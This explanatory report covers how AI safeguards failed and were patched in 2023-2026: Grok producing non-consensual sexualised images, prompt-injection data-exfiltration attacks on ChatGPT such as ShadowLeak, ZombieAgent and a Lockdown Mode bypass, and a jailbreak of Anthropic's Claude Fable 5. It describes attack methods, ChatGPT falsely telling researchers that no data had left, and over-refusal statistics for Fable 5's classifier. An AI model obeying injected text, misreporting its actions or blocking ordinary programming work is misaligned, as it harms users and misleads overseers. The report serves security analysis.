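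For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed. Grok produced the image for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January, according to the full results in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. xAI answered detailed questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies" and did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

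In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the Reuters reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. People who got forbidden pictures out of Bing had hidden what they wanted behind harmless words, but Grok complied even when the reporters stated the harm outright. Whatever xAI had added in January apparently took little account of consent.

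Not all of the 24 failed requests were blocked by a safeguard. Only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person.

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Existing safeguards could evidently block requests this blunt. Reuters did not ask any of the systems for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its figures do not show how Grok's chatbot would have handled those requests.

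At the start of February, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress men. When he uploaded photos of himself, Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Grok appeared to have stopped undressing women in some cases, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). Most of the public outcry had concerned women and children, and xAI seems to have designed its fix around those complaints. In Bouchaud's December sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so even a perfect block for women would have missed about a fifth of the people shown this way.

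Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, which may have raised their success rate. That cannot fully explain the rate, because Grok also put a woman in a bikini after a reporter said she had not given permission.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that on 20 January Grok refused a request from Euronews for a sexual image and replied that xAI now blocked such pictures of real people. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence of what they do. On 19 January, AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Many of those pictures may have shown invented adults, which xAI allows. But the researchers also found deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who appeared to be minors, which they passed to the French authorities.

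Sexualised edits continued to appear on X in the spring. In April, the American campaign group NCOSE (2026) reported that NBC News had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, which users had posted publicly over about a month. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands a day in January, although journalists searching by hand will have missed many. IBTimes UK reported that users of the Grok website often got explicit material past the filters by avoiding explicit words, as people had done with Microsoft's Designer two years earlier.

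### Whether users or xAI were to blame

Musk held users responsible from the start. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what the model produces. X also said it removed illegal content and permanently suspended the accounts behind it, according to TechSpot. On 14 January, Musk invited people to try to "break" Grok's image moderation. He seemed to assume that only a deliberate attack could still produce a forbidden image.

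That idea fits some of the later cases, in which users reworded their requests to get past a filter, but not the millions of images made before 9 January. AI Forensics stressed that a short, plain request had been enough to produce those images, and argued that xAI could not claim the misuse was unforeseeable. The Reuters requests later that month were just as plain.

Users who make such pictures can be at fault, and in Britain they can be prosecuted. But punishment is a slow safeguard that deals with one person at a time. About 8,500 different users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, which covered only eight days and part of the bot's output.

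Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, blames the company's own choices, arguing that xAI removed guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, this could help explain why the fixes came late and covered so little, since a team that small would have struggled to test four entry points against even a modest list of requests.

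### What regulators had decided by December 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, blocking Grok by 12 January, before X announced the rule on revealing clothing. The larger investigations took far longer. The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had made no finding against X when it last reported on its case in October.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a site. In February it announced an audit in which its staff would test X and the Grok tab using their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content,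 as recorded in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had also found that some age-restricted pornography on X was open to accounts without proof of age. X fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

Ofcom's powers had much the same limits as X's fix. On 3 February it concluded that xAI, the company behind the separate app and website, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, so it could pursue only X. The Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

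AI Forensics described a similar gap in EU law. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It applies to X, but in January it did not cover Grok's own app and website. Pressure on X alone therefore gave xAI a reason to leave the capability on its own site.

The Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January. One issue is whether X should have assessed Grok as a risk before the scandal. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to it that X had to include it in the reports, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out built-in services as they choose.

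In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which is a formal demand, not a ruling that the company broke the law. Thirty-five state attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it was preventing such images, according to the trade site Android Headlines.

The clearest legal change is a new EU ban on "nudification" tools, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), companies may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material. These safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection. Because the duty applies to the AI system rather than to a social network, it should cover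 the app and the website as well as the reply bot.

The ban also has gaps. It covers images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or of sexually explicit acts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), so it may not cover the many pictures from January that showed women in bikinis. Enforcement depends on national authorities, and in late November 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

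## ChatGPT's data leaks: one weakness fixed several times, 2023 to 2026

xAI's restrictions missed some of the entry points through which people reached Grok. OpenAI has had the reverse problem with ChatGPT. Since 2023 it has repeatedly closed a route by which private data could leave the service, and security researchers have repeatedly found another. The researchers staged these leaks themselves and did not report any real victims. They usually told OpenAI first and published the dates later, so this case gives better measurements of patch latency than the image scandals do.

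### How a model leaks what it reads

The attacker in a prompt injection is usually someone other than the user. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT to summarise the day's emails. One email is from a stranger and contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find a colleague's phone number and send it to a website. The user sees an ordinary message, but the model also reads the hidden text and may follow the stranger's instructions as well as the user's.

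A leak can happen only when the model has access to private data, reads text that an outsider could have written, and can send data out. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, even if the model obeys every hidden instruction.

A web address alone can carry data out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address requested, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If the address contains a phone number, the site's owner can read the number in the log. An image can leak data this way without a click, because the browser fetches it as soon as ChatGPT displays it.

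### The image link and the link check, 2023 to 2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image route to OpenAI in early April 2023. OpenAI had no reward programme for reported flaws at the time, so he argued his case by email. The weakness became public on 14 April, when Willison (2023) described an attack by Roman Samoilenko that used it. OpenAI fixed the weakness in December, about eight and a half months after Rehberger's first report. Rehberger noticed the fix the morning after a live demonstration in which the leak had still worked, and Willison linked to his findings on 21 December.

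With the fix, ChatGPT's website checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before showing the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger tested the check that same morning by splitting text into single characters. Nine of the 36 letters and digits got through. This leak was slower, less complete and easier to notice than the original, so the patch had some value, but Rehberger bypassed it in less than a day. The iPhone app did not use the check and remained open to the original attack.

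Rehberger had also reported the weakness to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had it too. Microsoft fixed it in May 2023, about seven months before OpenAI, with a browser setting that generally stopped the page from loading images. A browser can enforce such a rule without judging whether each image is safe. OpenAI still allowed images from other sites and tried to judge each address, which Willison found "a bit weird".

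OpenAI did not publish how the check worked. Rehberger worked out parts of it and found that it allowed some large domains where anyone could rent space and read the visitor logs. He reported this bypass and several others in October 2024. Some of the bypasses still worked the following year, when he demonstrated how to steal a user's recent chat history in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He had asked OpenAI for news several times in the month before publishing and received none.

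The security company Tenable also bypassed the check, and its *TRA-2025-06* (2025) listed the problem as unresolved. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025, about ten months after Rehberger's report, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

By then an attacker had more to steal, because ChatGPT could draw on earlier chats, stored memories and connected email accounts as well as the current conversation. Tenable's *HackedGPT* described seven weaknesses and attack techniques, some of which could expose those memories and chats.

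### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025

The link check controlled which images ChatGPT displayed to the user. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and can also read a connected mailbox. Radware, a security company, found no comparable restriction on the sites the agent could open, and used a single email to make it send out personal details from an inbox. The user saw no sign of the leak. An employer's security software would have missed it too, because the agent's requests came from OpenAI's servers and the data never crossed the employer's network.

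Radware's *ShadowLeak* dates the report of the flaw to 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. If "early August" means the first ten days of the month, the fix came 44 to 53 days after the report.

OpenAI now barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. The model could open an address exactly as supplied, but could no longer add data such as a phone number to the end. On 26 September Radware reported an attack it called ZombieAgent, which got round this rule. It split the data into very small pieces and sent each one through an address that ChatGPT could open unchanged. Rehberger had split data the same way to get past the link check in December 2023, so OpenAI could have tested the new rule against a known attack. The time to bypass was seven to eight weeks.

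ZombieAgent also bypassed a restriction on ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it was already using a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterward. Radware used this gap and a shared file to plant instructions in the memory, which ChatGPT then followed in every later chat.

The log in Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that Bugcrowd, which handles reports of security flaws for OpenAI, confirmed on 30 September that it had reproduced the attack, four days after the report. OpenAI's fix came on 16 December, 81 days after the report. The log does not show how much of the 77 days between the confirmation and the fix OpenAI spent building it, and how much passed before anyone started.

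### Known addresses and other ways out

OpenAI responded to ZombieAgent by stopping the agent from opening links in emails, except those to well-known addresses, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. In early 2026 the company explained its general approach to deciding which links are safe. An OpenAI program visits public web pages and records their addresses in an index. ChatGPT may open an address that is in this index or that the user has typed, but treats a newly invented one as unsafe. The indexing program cannot access users' conversations, so the addresses it collects should not contain secrets from them.

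The choice of address can still carry information. If an attacker controls *N* indexed pages and can see which one ChatGPT opens, each visit reveals up to log₂ *N* bits. With 36 pages that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak in its paper. Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT should never open the same address twice in a session, which would limit the leak but not eliminate it. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

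He also warned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the safeguard and might build features without it. PromptArmor, another security company, found such a gap in the log viewer that OpenAI provides to developers who build on its models. The viewer displayed images from outside sites, so the 2023 leak worked there. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said it was working on a fix.

Data could also leak through the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from it but still allowed lookups, the queries that turn a website's name into a numerical address, which can also carry data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and completed the fix on 20 February 2026. The researchers do not say when they reported the problem to OpenAI, so patch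 latency is unknown.

### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for organisations with enterprise, education or healthcare plans, and on 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts. Earlier fixes each dealt with a particular route, but Lockdown Mode restricts many at once. It turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these limits as deterministic, meaning they apply the same way whatever the model has read.

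OpenAI said risk might remain through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

Check Point, which had studied the code-running environment, also found a way past the new setting, Lockdown Mode. Since February, ChatGPT had been able to show a working preview of a web page inside a conversation. The preview ran in a sandbox, a closed-off area that kept the page away from the user's data and from outside sites. But the sandbox's settings allowed pop-up windows, which could open outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's limits did not apply. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported the findings on 5 November.

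The worst version affected ChatGPT's older desktop app. If a user talked to a malicious custom version of ChatGPT there, it could send the whole chat history to an attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the two permissions responsible. Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (2026) reports that Check Point retested the technique and found it no longer worked.

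### The intervals

In the table, patch latency is the time from the first report to OpenAI until the patch. The next leak may use a different route, since the harm is the same however private data gets out.

| Weakness or safeguard | Reported to OpenAI | Fix in force | Patch latency | Next leak shown | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image links | Early April 2023 | By 21 December 2023 | About 8½ months | Within a day, in part | One channel, on the website only |
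| Gaps in the link check | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | About 10 months | 26 September 2025, after 4 to 8 weeks | The same channel, more tightly |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 44 to 53 days | 26 September 2025, after 47 to 56 days | One channel, altered web addresses |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days | By 20 February 2026, after at most 66 days | One channel, links in emails |
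| Code-running environment | Not published | 20 February 2026 | Unknown | By 18 September 2026, after at most 210 days | One channel, lookups |
| Lockdown Mode | No single report | 13 February 2026 | Does not apply | By 18 September 2026, after at most 217 days | Many channels, for users who turn it on |
| Pop-ups in the page preview | Not published | 18 September 2026 | Unknown | None in Check Point's retest | One channel, pop-ups |

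Lockdown Mode was the only fix meant to remove one of the three conditions for a leak, the ability to send data out. The other fixes each narrowed that ability in one place.

These records exist partly because a leak of user data, unlike most jailbreaks, counts as a conventional security flaw. Bugcrowd accepted and logged both of Radware's reports. The true time to bypass may still be shorter than the table shows, because a researcher may find a bypass weeks before reporting it, and an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it.

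The four known delays before a fix range from about six weeks to ten months, while Microsoft and xAI changed their image generators within days of a public scandal. Private reporting probably explains some of the difference. It keeps the method from attackers while the developer works on a fix, but it also puts no public pressure on the developer. Publicity among specialists did not bring a quick fix in 2023, when the image-link leak had been public for about eight months before OpenAI acted. Large numbers of users were not openly exploiting that leak, as they were with Grok.

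### Detecting bad text or limiting the system

None of these fixes stopped the model from treating a stranger's text as an instruction. Like the NCSC, Radware's advisory *ZombieAgent* (2026) argues that the cause is structural. The developer writes a rule against the last attack, and the next attacker finds a method the rule allows.

In Radware's ShadowLeak trials, Deep Research detected the first versions of the malicious email and refused to act on them. When the email was reworded, OpenAI's restrictions stopped the agent on some attempts but not others. The final wording succeeded every time in repeated tests, with no change to the model or its training.

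Training a model to spot suspicious text also does not help if the model treats the harmful step as harmless. In Check Point's work on the code-running environment, ChatGPT treated that environment as unable to send data out, so it did not flag the lookups as a transfer it should refuse. When the researchers asked whether their uploaded file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not, while their server was receiving a patient's name and medical assessment.

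Developers can respond to the structural argument by accepting that attackers will sometimes fool the model and limiting what a fooled model can do. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on an AI system that an attack could also subvert. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, also recommends restricting agents' access, along with using software that continuously compares an agent's actions with the user's goals. Such a monitor could catch leaks that a fixed rule misses, but if it is a language model reading the same email, an attacker may be able to fool it too.

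Data could still get out in Lockdown Mode because of a fault in ordinary code, so the bypass is weak evidence against relying on limits. Check Point found a window that OpenAI had left outside the restrictions, and did not have to get a dangerous request past a classifier. OpenAI could then close this route completely by deleting two permissions, much as a programmer repairs an SQL injection. It could not fix the link check this way, because after every repair the check still had to distinguish safe addresses from unsafe ones.

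Limits therefore seem easier to repair than detection, but they work only if the developer has found every route by which data can leave. OpenAI's restriction on browsing keeps live requests inside its network, whereas the pop-up opened on the user's computer. New features also add routes. OpenAI released the page preview and Lockdown Mode in February 2026, but Check Point does not say when OpenAI set the faulty permissions, so the gap may have existed from the start or opened later. In late October another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview that let an attacker take over an account through a shared chat.

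It is harder to say whether limits also last longer. Lockdown Mode lasted up to 217 days before a known bypass, while the link check lasted less than one day. But Rehberger was already attacking image links when the check appeared, and researchers may have paid less attention to Lockdown Mode because it was optional and at first available only to organisations.

An OpenAI help page warns that prompt injections hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make answers wrong in Lockdown Mode. Organisations can also allow selected apps in this mode, which may give data another way to leak.

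Most people will never turn on Lockdown Mode, because it removes live browsing and the agent features, and OpenAI says most users do not need it. Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from taking data. OpenAI says in its published answers to users' questions that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence for that view, because a leak like ShadowLeak leaves no trace on the victim's device or network, and OpenAI would have to look for it in its own records.

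## Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: withdrawal and a new classifier, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strict filters that users could not switch off, unlike OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode. Researchers at Amazon got past one of the filters within about two days. The US government then restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that stopped the reported technique but also blocked harmless programming work more often.

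### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity filters, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers sent risky cybersecurity requests and most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

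At launch, Anthropic wrote that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke single exchanges within hours and longer agent tasks within days, according to CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic described the institute's work as progress towards a universal jailbreak and said it probably could not rule such jailbreaks out. 0DIN, which tests models against known jailbreaks, found that 11 older jailbreaks still worked at launch.

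Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company what Amazon researchers had found. The finding then reached the government almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that other companies' models worried him too.

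On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, which limit what technology may leave the country, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. US rules can treat giving a foreigner access as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 p.m.

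Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Security experts quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) expected a fix to take weeks and said it might not prevent new jailbreaks. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

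Patch latency was 20 to 22 days measured from Amazon's report to Anthropic, or 19 days from the first public reports, which included Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the evening of the order. For nearly all of that time, outside users could not misuse Fable 5 because they had no access to it. The withdrawal was itself a patch, which Anthropic completed within five hours of the order. It blocked all legitimate use as well as every route to the harm.

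### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. She said in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

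Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes a test on open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. The researchers got help when they asked for repairs instead, and after several more steps by hand they had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

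People had also used rewording to get past Microsoft's image filters, but they were disguising requests for forbidden pictures. The reworded request to Fable was one that any programmer might make in good faith. Moussouris considered the request ordinary defensive work, and Kahn (2026) reported her view that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique.

The test scripts are the hardest part to classify. To check a repair, a programmer often writes a script that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the new one. An attacker could use the same script as a starting point for attacking an unpatched computer. This is a typical dual-use problem, because a programmer and an attacker may send identical requests. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited.

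### How serious the jailbreak was

The government took the finding to mean that the barrier between Fable 5 and the abilities of Mythos had failed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave this account on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

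Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported a broader claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Moussouris describes a much narrower finding in the Amazon paper.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

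Anthropic has the better evidence on how severe the demonstrated behaviour was. It named the models it had compared, and an outside expert agreed that the work in the paper was modest. But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers used, which were already known or deliberately planted. Fable 5's advantage over weaker models is in finding harder flaws. If a request to repair simple code could get past the classifier, officials had reason to ask, despite Anthropic's comparison, whether a similar request would also get past it when the code was complicated and its flaws were undiscovered.

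Moussouris argued that even if the risk were larger, a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot reach, to match Fable and Mythos within months. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the controls.

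The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on the Friday. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything. An official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Both statements can be true, since the company had warned publicly at launch that its safeguards would not be perfect.

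Anthropic could not have retrained a classifier in 90 minutes. It might have made the existing one stricter, but a filter strict enough to block requests for code repairs would also have blocked much of the work programmers bought the model for. In practice, it could either withdraw Fable 5 or try to persuade the government that withdrawal was unnecessary, and it chose the latter. Officials could fairly call that a refusal to act immediately, but it is weaker evidence that the company was unwilling to fix the problem at all.

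Other disputes may have influenced the government. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon after a disagreement over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for publicly available AI systems.

### How the safety margin works

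Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depended on the threshold at which its classifier blocked requests. Suppose a classifier gives every request a score from 0 to 100, and the requests the developer wants to stop score 70 or more. A user who rewords a request to lower its score from 80 to 60 gets an answer if the classifier blocks at 70, but not if it blocks at 40. At the lower threshold, taking 20 points off a score only helps with requests that originally scored between 40 and 60, most of which were harmless.

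The band from 40 to 70 is the safety margin. It absorbs small errors and weak jailbreaks, but the classifier also blocks every honest user whose request falls into it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. This makes serious jailbreaks harder to find but doesn't rule them out, because a jailbreak that lowers the score by 50 points would still get through.

In early July Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that it trains the classifier to tell apart:

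| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
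| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, although some will be blocked by mistake |

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which is more serious, unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, and has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

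Most of what Amazon reported fits that description, since repairing known flaws is benign and finding flaws that weaker models can find is low-risk. The code that demonstrated an exploit fits less well. Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating them automatically. It makes an exception for finding flaws that other models can already find, but doesn't state one for exploiting them. At least one of the outputs may therefore have gone beyond the margin by Anthropic's own categories, even if a demonstration on a known or planted flaw is far from a working attack.

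### Retraining a classifier from written rules

Anthropic retrains a classifier to make it catch one particular behaviour without blocking more content across the board. Retraining starts with what the company calls the classifier's constitution, a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic described this process most fully for its biology classifier and probably used a similar one for its cybersecurity classifier.

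Staff begin by rewriting the rules. A rule that covers a whole subject is simple but blocks too much, so they add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, such as a patient asking what a blood test result means. Experts inside and outside the company comment on the draft, because a rule that looks clear to an engineer may interfere with routine laboratory work.

The company then creates training data based on the rules. The most useful examples are presumably pairs of similar requests, one allowed and one prohibited. After retraining, staff check that the classifier still blocks harmful requests, allows the new exceptions and resists attempts to fool it.

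For the June patch, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targeted the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. According to the company, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Commerce Department restricted the model when it was protected by the old safeguards.

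Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also tied the 99% figure to the technique that had prompted the controls. The figure is a success rate against a known attack, so it doesn't measure coverage of other attacks or the effect of repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. In practice, repeated attempts may fail for the same reason, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

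The fallback makes the patch's benefit harder to judge. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse, but in Moussouris's account of the Amazon test, only Fable 5 refused the plainly worded security review. If Anthropic was right that the reported behaviour was harmless, blocking it in Fable 5 prevented little harm. The patch matters more if the same technique would have exposed abilities that only Fable 5 has.

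Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, so her first claim was too strong unless she meant every version of it. Her second claim was right, as Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 2 July, the day after the model returned, Moussouris published a follow-up titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

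### Why a small error rate blocks so many harmless requests

Before the patch, Anthropic's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all the users affected may have been harmless, because very few users are attackers.

Anthropic has not published the share of harmful sessions, so the figures in this example are invented but chosen to stay under its 5% limit. Out of one million sessions, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless sessions.

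| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 40,095 | 959,905 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 40,095 blocked sessions, 99 are harmful, or about 0.25%. The classifier interrupts about 404 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops. For half of all blocks to be correct, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless sessions from 4% to about 0.01% while still catching the same number of attackers.

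Making this classifier strict enough to raise its false-positive rate from 4% to 5% would block about 10,000 more harmless sessions. It would catch at most one more harmful session, because it was missing only one. That may still be worthwhile if the missed session could lead to an attack on a hospital or a power grid. A single block is also weak evidence that the user is an attacker. A developer that banned everyone whose request triggered this classifier would ban hundreds of innocent people for each attacker.

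A fallback reduces the harm from each mistake, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model, but does not eliminate it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5 in June, before the new classifier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards interfered, which took it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, roughly three times Anthropic's upper figure for ordinary sessions. People doing technical work therefore probably triggered the filters far more often than the average user.

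Some blocks are triggered by material the user did not type, because the classifiers also check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A programmer could trigger one by opening a file that contains a security report. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, after which the same earlier message may trigger another block. Companies that use the API have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves. Otherwise, their software gets a refusal instead of an answer.

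### Claimed jailbreaks before and after the return

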